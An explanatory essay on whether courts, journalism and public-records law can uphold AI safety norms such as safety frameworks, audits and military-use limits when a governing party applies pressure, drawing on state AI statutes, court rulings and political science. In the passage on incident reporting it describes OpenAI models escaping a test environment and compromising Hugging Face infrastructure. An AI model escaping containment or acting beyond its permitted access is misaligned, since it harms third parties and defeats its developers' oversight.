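# Whether courts, journalism and freedom-of-information law can uphold AI safety norms under partisan pressure

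## What AI safety norms are and which institutions stand behind them

An AI safety norm is a practice that companies or governments are expected to follow to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, though they face no legal penalty for breaking it. Much of the restraint on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, comes from such norms. A small number of mostly American companies build these models. Defenders of the norms usually argue that a breach still has consequences, because journalists can expose it, people can use public-records law to obtain documents about it, and an injured party can sometimes contest it in court. People disagree about whether these checks still work when a governing party puts pressure on the courts, the press or government agencies.

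Outside auditing is one current AI safety norm. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House. The news outlet Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company that misses the deadline will not have broken the law.

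A law attaches a penalty to violations. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. An institution is a standing body with its own powers and procedures, such as the office of California's attorney general, which alone can sue for that fine. An institution acts as a check on a company or official when it is outside their control and can expose, delay, reverse or punish their conduct.

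### How a norm became a law in California

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several leading companies wrote such policies before any law required one. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces these findings in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

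Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, a broader bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harms from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of academics to propose an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found that the industry had "not yet coalesced around norms for transparency". It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with published safety information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting accidents. SB 53 followed within months. A California State Assembly committee analysis described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

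The statute applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about whether it has complied, now violates state law.

The company still largely chooses what its framework contains. The statute lists ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, and the company describes its approach to each. It can also weaken a commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore preserves much of the old norm. If a developer drops an inconvenient promise and gives a poor reason, the attorney general may have no case, and the consequences for the company depend on who reads the reason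 and objects. Some analysts prefer this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

### The main norms

Five practices come up again and again in disputes over AI safety:

- Before releasing a model, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised.
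- The developer publishes what it found, often in a document called a system card that comes out with the model.
- People who do not work for the developer get enough access to check its safety claims.
- Employees can raise concerns about danger without losing their jobs.
- A government that uses a model accepts the developer's limits on military and surveillance uses, for example a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

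The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, makes the case for outside evaluators in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when verifiable evidence is what counts.

California's SB 53 supports these practices very unevenly. It supports publication most, requiring large developers to release summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model. Developers must also disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. The whistleblower chapter protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not when they talk to a reporter. The law provides no support for limits on military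 use. It excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Those limits therefore depend on what a company can negotiate and on the government's willingness to accept a refusal.

### What is binding in December 2026

No US federal statute governs frontier AI. Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework as of September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The three main proposals compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) were still bills or drafts on 4 December.

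Three states have passed AI safety laws, but only California's, which took effect in January 2026, is in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has opened registration for developers and that its attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the act.

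Illinois went further with an act signed on 6 July 2026, the first to make developers retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties. Until then, the annual outside audit remains a norm across the United States, whatever the six companies do by the end of this month.

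The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the president warned states not to regulate AI, they were "increasingly doing just that". Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three statutes are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since the developers operate everywhere. All three statutes also let a developer meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, if any are adopted.

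The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. Companies may sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments, to demonstrate compliance with the act, and OpenAI has done so. The Commission has indicated that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the code.

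An accident in July 2026 exposed gaps in such laws. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the act's definition of a serious incident covers death, disrupted critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, the act did not require OpenAI to report the accident. The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but neither is legally binding. California's statute similarly requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. An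 executive order in California now directs state officials to recommend a wider definition.

### What each institution can do

A court can order a company or an agency to stop doing something or to carry out a duty. It can also set aside an unlawful government decision, award money and compel the parties to hand over documents. But someone with a legal right at stake has to sue first, and a broken norm does not by itself give anyone such a right. Under SB 53, for example, a protected employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court may order the company to stop while the case continues, but an ordinary Californian cannot sue for the fine when a developer ignores its framework. Courts also practise judicial deference, accepting the executive's judgement on some matters, above all national security, without deciding the question afresh.

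The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency in writing. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and the requester can challenge a refusal in court. FOIA doesn't apply to companies, so it covers a developer's internal test results only if an agency has a copy, and even then the exemption for trade secrets may let the agency withhold them. States have their own records laws, which new AI statutes can narrow. California's SB 53 gives the state more information about AI accidents, but it exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from models that developers use internally, and whistleblower reports from the state's records law. Beginning in 2027, the public will get a yearly summary with the names removed.

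Reporters cannot compel anyone to give them information, but they can uncover material that nobody has filed or published by talking to insiders, obtaining leaked documents and comparing what officials say with what they do. They can also investigate private companies, which FOIA does not cover. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), that staff at the government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement may leave few records for a FOIA request to find.

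That testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. The AP story uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though Hashim and colleagues still used the old abbreviation in December. CAISI tests advanced models, which gives the government a source of technical knowledge besides the developers' accounts. Since August 2026, developers may also show the government their models before release, under a framework that the administration has not published. Hashim and colleagues regard the administration's current approach as de facto licensing, though no statute creates a licence. Unlike a court or a newspaper, CAISI is under the president's control. It is independent of the companies, so it can check a developer, but it is poorly placed to check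 the White House.

### What counts as partisan pressure

Partisan pressure is the use of public power or party loyalty to make an institution favour one party's interests over its own rules. This definition excludes policy changes made within those rules. Elections are supposed to change what government does, and a new administration may replace agency heads, drop a programme or ask CAISI to study different risks. People who want elected officials to have more say over AI regard such changes as democracy working properly.

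Corruption is a different wrong, in which an official bends the rules for private gain. A tester who takes a developer's money to soften a finding is corrupt whichever party is in office. In industry capture, an agency comes to treat the interests of the companies it oversees as its own, often without anyone breaking a rule, and the companies benefit under either party. Real cases can combine all of these, as might happen if a president shields a donor's company from a safety test.

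President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed frontier models, and his successor rescinded it. Any president may withdraw a predecessor's executive order, so the repeal was a lawful change of policy. It may still have weakened AI safety norms. When a norm loses support without anyone acting improperly, its defenders can object politically but have no legal complaint.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that partisan pressure can be hard to establish even when an agency punishes a critic. Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "all lawful use" of its Claude models because it would not permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company with a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in California, concluded that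 the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising the administration. If she is right, officials used a security power for a purpose its rules do not allow, which meets most of the definition of partisan pressure. Meeting the rest would require showing that the punishment served a party and did not just reflect the department's irritation. A federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a designation under a different statute, upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case. Both sides agree that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but they disagree about the supply-chain-risk designation.

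Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the appeals court majority in favour of the Trump administration's Pentagon. Judge Lin, who ruled against the government, is a Biden appointee. All three rulings fit a pattern of judges siding with the party that appointed them, but the appeals court dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, named by George H. W. Bush.

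The vote alone does not meet the definition, because presidents choose judges whose legal philosophy they like, and such judges will often agree with them in good faith. Evidence of partisan pressure would have to come from the reasoning, such as a rule that the judges apply to one party's government but not to the other's. The majority read the statute's word "manipulate" in a broad dictionary sense that requires no bad intent. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Congress meant hostile, covert conduct. That is a serious argument that the judges misread the law, but judges of every party sometimes do so, and a misreading is not by itself evidence of partisan pressure.

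## The argument that norms depend on courts, the press and public records

The worry about partisan pressure extends well beyond one company's contracts. If AI safety norms bind only because courts, reporters and public-records law support them, a party that subdues those institutions can ignore the norms. This argument has five premises, each of which is falsifiable.

1. *Most AI safety norms carry no penalty of their own.* This would be false if legislatures had turned most of the norms into law, with fines big enough for a developer to care about. The new state laws make the premise less true than it was in 2024, though California's leaves much of the old voluntary system in place.
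2. *The norms bind mainly because outsiders can expose a breach and contest it.* Developers that kept costly promises when nobody could have caught them cheating would count against this. So would developers that suffered nothing after a well-publicised breach.
3. *Courts, the press and records law work only while officials comply with them and tolerate them.* A counterexample would be a government that openly defied a court and had to give way regardless, perhaps because banks, contractors or state governments carried out the order without it.
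4. *Partisan pressure can end that compliance.* The best evidence against this would be a run of governing parties that had the motive and the votes to break free of the checks, tried to, and failed.
5. *Nothing else constrains developers and governments as much.* This would fall if elections, customers, insurers, employees or foreign regulators changed conduct more than exposure and litigation did.

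The conclusion is that nobody can rely on AI safety norms to restrain a determined party in power. This is a claim about reliability, so all five premises could be true and every norm could still survive because no party tried hard enough to break them. The argument also has a gap, because several weaker constraints might together be enough even if none is as strong as these institutions. A defender can reply that the weaker constraints mostly depend on the information these institutions provide, since voters and customers cannot punish a breach they have not heard about. That seems right for most cases, though employees and foreign regulators may have their own sources.

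A different objection is that exposing and contesting a breach often comes too late to matter. A Boston Review essay on two books about government secrecy made this point about mass surveillance: "A checking power is not the same as an undoing power." Congress or a judge may stop one use of the data, but the government keeps the data, the computers and the trained staff, and can start another programme. The same problem arises with an AI model whose weights anyone can download, because a court can fine the developer but cannot recall the copies. Exposure therefore does most for AI safety when the prospect of it deters a breach, and deterrence depends on what people expect the institutions to do next time.

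### Why officials obey when they could refuse

The institutions that are supposed to uphold unwritten norms partly depend on unwritten norms themselves. Federal judges rely on the US Marshals, who belong to the Justice Department, to enforce their orders. Political appointees supervise the staff who answer records requests, and reporters who publish secrets depend to some extent on prosecutors choosing not to pursue them.

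The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt wrote about norms of this kind in *How Democracies Die* (2018). One is forbearance, declining to use a legal power fully because doing so would damage the system. A president could lawfully pardon officials who defy judges, for example, and a congressional majority could lawfully add seats to the Supreme Court and fill them with allies. Levitsky and Ziblatt pair forbearance with mutual toleration, the acceptance of one's rivals as legitimate contenders for office. The two weaken together, because people who come to see the other party as a danger to the country will regard restraint as a mistake. Politicians who want to escape the checks seldom attack democracy openly. *Countering Authoritarian Behavior in Democracies* reports the general finding that they present themselves as democrats while curtailing institutions such as the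 media and the courts.

The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule gives a more exact account of such rules in *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013). American courts treat a federal agency as independent if the president may dismiss its head only for cause, that is, for a stated failing such as neglect of duty. Vermeule argues that this legal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. No statute gives it to the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, yet everyone treats them as if they had it. On his reading, no written law stopped a president from firing the chair of the Federal Reserve either. Modern presidents had not done so, even though they would often gain from looser money before an election. Meanwhile, some agencies with full legal protection follow the White House or lobbyists.

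Vermeule argues that agencies are independent when a convention protects them. A convention is a regular pattern of political behaviour that people follow from a sense of obligation. Presidents pardon a turkey every Thanksgiving, but this is not a convention, because nobody would retaliate against a president who stopped.

He distinguishes two senses of obligation. In the thin sense, officials follow a convention because they fear the consequences of breaking it, usually retaliation by opponents or a public backlash. In the thick sense, they believe breaking it would be wrong. Thin obligation can vanish as soon as the threat of retaliation stops being credible, while thick obligation should last longer but depends on the individual officials who hold that belief, many of whom a president can replace.

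Thin obligation works best when two parties expect to take turns in office. In Britain, a new government does not publish its predecessor's confidential papers, plausibly because it expects to have papers of its own one day. Vermeule points to models in which judicial independence arises similarly, with each party choosing not to interfere with the courts while in power so that they can protect it later. This requires parties that expect to alternate, dislike risk and care enough about the distant future. The models also allow a worse outcome, in which each side responds to the other's last breach by committing another.

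Recent dismissals of agency heads look a little like that worse outcome. A Federalist Society article described President Biden's removal of the Social Security commissioner and the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board as unprecedented. President Trump went further in his second term. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power*, he has removed a number of agency leaders who had fixed terms and explicit protection against dismissal from Congress.

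Both presidents' conduct can also be read more favourably. The Federalist Society article notes that Biden's removals had support in recent Supreme Court decisions, which treat removal as part of the executive power that the Constitution gives the president. People who hold this view think that an agency outside the president's control is not accountable to anyone voters can remove. They see the old convention as the problem and its decline as a gain for democracy. This is a serious position on who should run a body such as CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, but it concerns control within the executive branch and gives no president a reason to disobey a court or punish a newspaper.

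Vermeule's account explains restraint between parties that fear each other, but it explains less about why everyone else would defend a third party. The political scientist Barry Weingast addressed that question in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). In his model, officials respect limits on their power when doing so is in their own interest. Such limits are self-enforcing because no higher authority has to impose them. If enough citizens react together against a violation, they can make it in officials' interest to respect the limits. But a government may abuse one group and leave the others alone, or even reward them, and people in different positions find it hard to agree on which violations they will all resist.

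Weingast and a co-author later applied the idea to the Supreme Court. They argue that a democratic constitution survives only if the actors able to disrupt it choose not to, and they cite research in which the median democracy lasted sixteen years. On this view, the long life of the American constitution needs explaining, and nobody should take it for granted when arguing about what will restrain a future government. The sanctions also depend on people refusing to go along, and capable AI might reduce that dependence.

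### When it pays to defend someone else

A small repeated game illustrates how partisanship can undo a self-enforcing limit. Its set-up and numbers are not Weingast's.

Suppose that in each round a government may abuse somebody, for instance by ignoring a court order that protects a company. A bystander can resist at a cost of 1, and if it does, the government backs down and stays deterred. If the bystander keeps quiet, deterrence ends. From then on it loses 3 in any round in which it is the target itself, which happens with probability *p*. The bystander cares somewhat less about the future than the present, so it counts a loss in the next round at 0.9 of its face value, a loss in the round after that at 0.81, and so on. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of

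3*p* × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 3*p* × 9 = 27*p*.

The bystander does better by resisting if 27*p* is greater than 1, which means that *p*, its chance of being the target in a given round, is above about 3.7%. A bystander that expects to be the target half the time has an expected loss of 13.5 if it keeps quiet and a loss of 1 if it resists, so it resists. A loyal supporter of the governing party may put the chance at 1%, which makes its expected loss from keeping quiet 0.27, so it keeps quiet.

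The two bystanders may value the rule of law equally. They differ only in whom they expect the government to target next. The supporter could be wrong, since a government that has escaped its checks may turn on former allies. A mistaken estimate of *p* is probably one of the more common reasons deterrence collapses.

Impatience has a similar effect. If the bystander values each round half as much as the one before, the sum in brackets falls from 9 to 1, and resisting is worthwhile only when *p* is above one third. A politician near retirement or a company short of cash may reason this way.

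The game so far assumes that one bystander can stop the abuse alone. Let *q* be the chance that enough others join in for resistance to work. Resisting is then worthwhile only if 27*pq* is greater than 1. A bystander that expects to be the target in one round out of ten needs to believe that *q* is above about 37%. If bystanders doubt that others will join in, they all stay quiet, including many who would have resisted together. Rival AI developers faced roughly this choice when they watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, though some of them also had a chance of winning the work.

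This gives courts and newspapers a second use, because a ruling or front-page report that an official has broken the law reaches many people at once, and each of them knows that the others have seen it. A ruling can raise *q* even when the judge cannot enforce the order. However, the effect depends on people in both parties believing the judge or the newspaper, and partisan pressure often involves telling one's own side not to believe them.

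### How much protection several checks give

Defenders of the current system often point out that it has many checks, so one can fail without disaster. How reassuring this is depends on whether the checks can substitute for one another and whether they fail for the same reasons. Another example with invented numbers shows the difference.

Three mediocre checks can together give strong protection if their failures are independent. For example, if a court, a newspaper and a records request each fail 30% of the time, and any one of them is enough to stop a breach, all three fail together in 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

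If there is also a 20% chance of a common cause, a single event that disables all three checks, the breach goes unanswered in that 20% of cases and in 2.7% of the remaining 80%. The total is about 22%, eight times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth check of the same quality only lowers the total to about 21%, while halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to about 12%. Separating the existing checks from one another would therefore protect AI safety norms better than creating more of them.

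A single cause could weaken the courts, the press and the records offices at once. If an agency classifies a safety evaluation, it can refuse a records request for the document, prosecutors can charge the employee who leaks it, and a judge may defer to the agency's view of the danger. A party with firm control of the White House and Congress could also act against all three institutions within the same few months.

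Often the checks must work in sequence. An insider or a records office has to disclose the breach, a reporter has to publish it, and a court has to rule on it. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, compared with 97% when any one check is enough. Including the common cause lowers the chance from 34% to about 27%. Adding a second independent route at one step, such as another source who could disclose the breach, would raise it from 34% to about 45%, leaving the common cause aside.

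Real disputes mix the two patterns. Sometimes publication alone embarrasses a company into changing course, and the courts are only a backup. A ban on a military use of AI, where the government is both the customer and the keeper of the records, looks much more like a chain. Nobody has measured the true probabilities, so the arithmetic cannot establish how safe the norms are. It does show that a long list of institutions is poor evidence of safety unless we know how they depend on each other.

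### The dispute over what restrains a president

Constitutional lawyers argued about this before frontier AI existed. Jack Goldsmith led the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, where he advised the executive branch on what the law allows. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he rejected the common view that the war on terrorism had freed the presidency from control. The Federation of American Scientists' review of the book summarises his picture of the president as a Gulliver tied down by a growing number of small threads.

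The checks came from journalists, human rights groups, government lawyers and inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. None was strong alone. Reporters revealed programmes, activists sued and filed records requests, and the CIA's own inspector general investigated its detention and interrogation of prisoners. Goldsmith thought that no CIA programme had ever undergone so much critical scrutiny. He credited the process with ending torture, reaffirming prisoners' right to challenge their detention and bringing military commissions under the law. He called the result "a harmonious system of mutual frustration". The reviewer found his account more persuasive because he did not share the aims of most of the people he was praising.

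Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule had argued nearly the opposite shortly before, in *The Executive Unbound*. They held that law constrains a modern president very little, because legislatures and courts act too late and know too little, especially in an emergency, and because Congress writes statutes that give the executive wide discretion. In their view, the main constraints are elections and public opinion. A president needs the public's trust to get anything done, and so has reasons for restraint even without pressure from judges.

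If Posner and Vermeule are right, the five-premise argument overstates the importance of the courts, and a party could defeat them without escaping control. Public opinion would still need the press, however, so only part of the argument would fail. In the later work *The third bound*, Vermeule describes conventions as a limit on executive discretion distinct from law and politics. A president whom neither judges nor voters are currently restraining might therefore still expect consequences for breaking an unwritten rule.

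Goldsmith has sounded much less confident since 2025. *In the Media*, a page on Executive Functions, the newsletter he writes with the lawyer Bob Bauer, collects his remarks to the press. In April 2025 he described the sidelining of his old office as part of a strategy to remove internal legal constraints on the president. He told the *New York Times* that the administration had not crushed the courts yet, "but they are trying to", and that the threat to the rule of law was much more dangerous than in Trump's first term. He also expected the administration's attacks on lower-court judges to hurt it with some Supreme Court justices. If he is right, pressure on courts can provoke the resistance it is meant to prevent, which is a reason to doubt that partisan pressure will succeed.

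Goldsmith's later assessment of the Supreme Court is more favourable. In *The Supreme Court's Vindication*, he argues that the Court kept its authority through the period, while a compliant Congress failed to act as a check. His statements suggest that the checks inside the executive branch failed first and that the Supreme Court, which the president cannot dismiss, held up. In 2012, by contrast, he had credited watchdogs inside the government with much of the oversight.

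The public administration scholar Donald Kettl found a similar division in Persuasion's *Unbalanced Powers* (2026). In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs by six votes to three, with two of his appointees in the majority. Judges threw out indictments of the former FBI director James Comey and of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and a grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress. Although pressure failed in these cases, Kettl thinks courts work too slowly, one narrow case at a time, to keep up with an administration that acts on many issues at once.

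Kettl's main example of a check that gave way is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In 2025 it found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had approved. In March 2026 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies that the GAO's views "are not binding on the Executive Branch". His office argued that courts, not an arm of Congress, should decide what the law means. The GAO's permanent head had left in December, and the administration was in no hurry to choose another. Private groups could use the GAO's findings in court, but when Kettl wrote, none had won a case over the withheld money. The GAO's influence had depended on agencies choosing to accept its findings, and it shrank once the White House told them they didn't have to.

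Court orders have more force than audit reports, but officials do not always follow them promptly or in full. *Constitutional Collision Course* (Perryman and Gilbert, November 2026) treated the administration's noncompliance with court orders as a current problem and asked Congress to help judges stop it. Still, the administration lost important cases and the Supreme Court kept its authority, although several weaker checks stopped working. The record up to the end of 2026 therefore supports the claim that checks need official compliance better than the claim that partisan pressure can end that compliance altogether.

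Not all of the weakening began with one party. *We have to deal with presidential power* (2025), an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune, accuses Trump's administration of eliminating the legal and customary checks inside the executive branch, but adds that many of the administration's efforts build on the excesses of earlier presidents from both parties. In *Concentration of Power in the Executive* (2025), which is mainly about war, the legal scholar Harold Koh names several causes of that concentration, including personalities, domestic institutions and increasingly extreme legal theories. A party that wants to escape limits on its power may find that its opponents have already weakened some of them.

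### How many voters punish their own side

Posner and Vermeule's position depends on voters, and so does the thin obligation that Vermeule describes. It therefore matters how many people will vote against their own party when it attacks a court or a newspaper. The best-known estimate comes from Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*

In Graham and Svolik's model, a voter loses something when a candidate's policies are far from the voter's own, and loses a further amount, *d*, when the candidate violates a democratic principle. Voters near the midpoint between two candidates have little policy reason to prefer either, so they will reject whichever one is undemocratic. With a single policy issue of weight *a* and a gap *g* between the candidates' platforms, the width of this central band is *d*/(*ag*), so doubling the gap halves the band. Polarisation can thus protect undemocratic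 politicians even when nobody's attachment to democracy has changed. Graham and Svolik call democracy self-enforcing when politicians expect that a violation would drive away enough of their own supporters to make them lose the election.

To measure this, they ran an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits. In some choices, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor of their own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The opponent instead had a harmless statement about legislative business. This design avoids asking people whether they support democracy, because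 nearly everyone says yes.

An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 percentage points, from 50.0% to 38.3%. The loss was only 3.5 points in contests where candidates combined party and policy in ways typical of real elections. When respondents had to cross party lines to punish a candidate, support for their own party's candidate fell from 63.1% to 54.8%, so only 13.1% of those who would otherwise have backed their party defected. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own side.

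Among undemocratic positions, attacks on the press and the courts drew the heaviest penalties. Candidates lost about 16 points for wanting to prosecute journalists who accused the governor of misconduct without revealing their sources, about 14 for wanting to ignore court rulings, and between 10 and 11 for supporting rule by executive order. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on the press and the courts, although respondents punished tax offences and extramarital affairs more severely.

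Graham and Svolik also compared their experiment with a real election. On the eve of Montana's special election for the US House in 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from the *Guardian*. Many absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, while people voting on election day had heard the news. The researchers compared how each group's vote had shifted since the previous election. Only politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte by voting across party lines, and he won 50.2% to 44.1%.

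Later experiments mostly confirm that few partisans defect, though some make the result look less bleak. Aarslew (2026), in *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, ran three survey experiments on election cheating in the United States. In the first, which described blatant fraud or misinformation by the respondent's own party, the share willing to vote for the other side rose by only 6.4 percentage points, but attachment to their own party fell by 28 points. Voters who stay loyal at the next election may still be drifting away, which would make the penalty slower than Graham and Svolik's figures imply. Aarslew also found signs that people lower their opinion of their party mainly when a news source friendly to it reports the violation. If so, exposure by a newspaper that only the other side trusts will do little to change the minds of the offending party's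 supporters.

The design of the ballot seems to affect how much voters punish undemocratic candidates. When Huang, Lovett and Helmke let people vote in several races at once, as Americans usually do, the penalty rose from 11% to 17.9%. These voters could reject one offender and still support the party in other races. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline*, pooled earlier experiments and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic conduct on average, but warned that the average obscures an important subset of contests. *Partisan or Principled?* (2025) reports two experiments with 2,352 participants in which Democrats and Republicans both tended to tolerate violations that helped their own party, though not always to the same degree.

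A loss of 3.5 points can decide a close election but makes no difference in a safe seat. Public opinion can therefore restrain a party that fears losing power, and has the least effect on one that is secure. The experiments also used violations that most people recognise. A developer that skips a safety test, or an agency that asks it to, breaks a more technical, less familiar rule. The electoral penalty is likely to be smaller unless voters have already learned from an accident why the test matters.

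## Company safety promises without legal enforcement

Voters are unlikely to punish a developer for skipping a safety test, so a lot depends on whether developers keep their promises when nobody forces them to. Since 2023 the leading companies have made many promises that no court or regulator enforces. Their record of keeping these promises bears on two premises of the argument: that breaking most AI safety norms carries no penalty, and that exposure and litigation constrain developers more than anything else does.

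### Promises to governments

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models in search of dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept them.

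At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to a further set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), each company was to assess severe risks, define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain what it would do if a model approached or crossed one, and publish its approach. The commitments did not specify what each threshold would mean in practice.

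Wang and colleagues did their own monitoring of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

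The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Every company published its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

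The scores measure how much of each promise an outsider could check, which for the average company was about half. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies chose to publish, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies did very well on labelling AI-generated images and audio partly because several of them had no models that produce either and passed automatically. The scores also do not measure whether a promise led a company to do anything it would not have done anyway.

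### How Anthropic rewrote its main promise

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the company, had worked out the basic idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The policy consisted of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. The company revised the policy in October 2024 and, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

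Anthropic had already loosened some details of its safety policy before 2026. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the testing interval to six months. In May 2025, when it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists both changes, so no reporter had to uncover them.

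The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the central promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it makes some commitments that apply if it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

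According to the research group GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. If Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less careful developers could take the lead. Anthropic (2026) also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to build alone.

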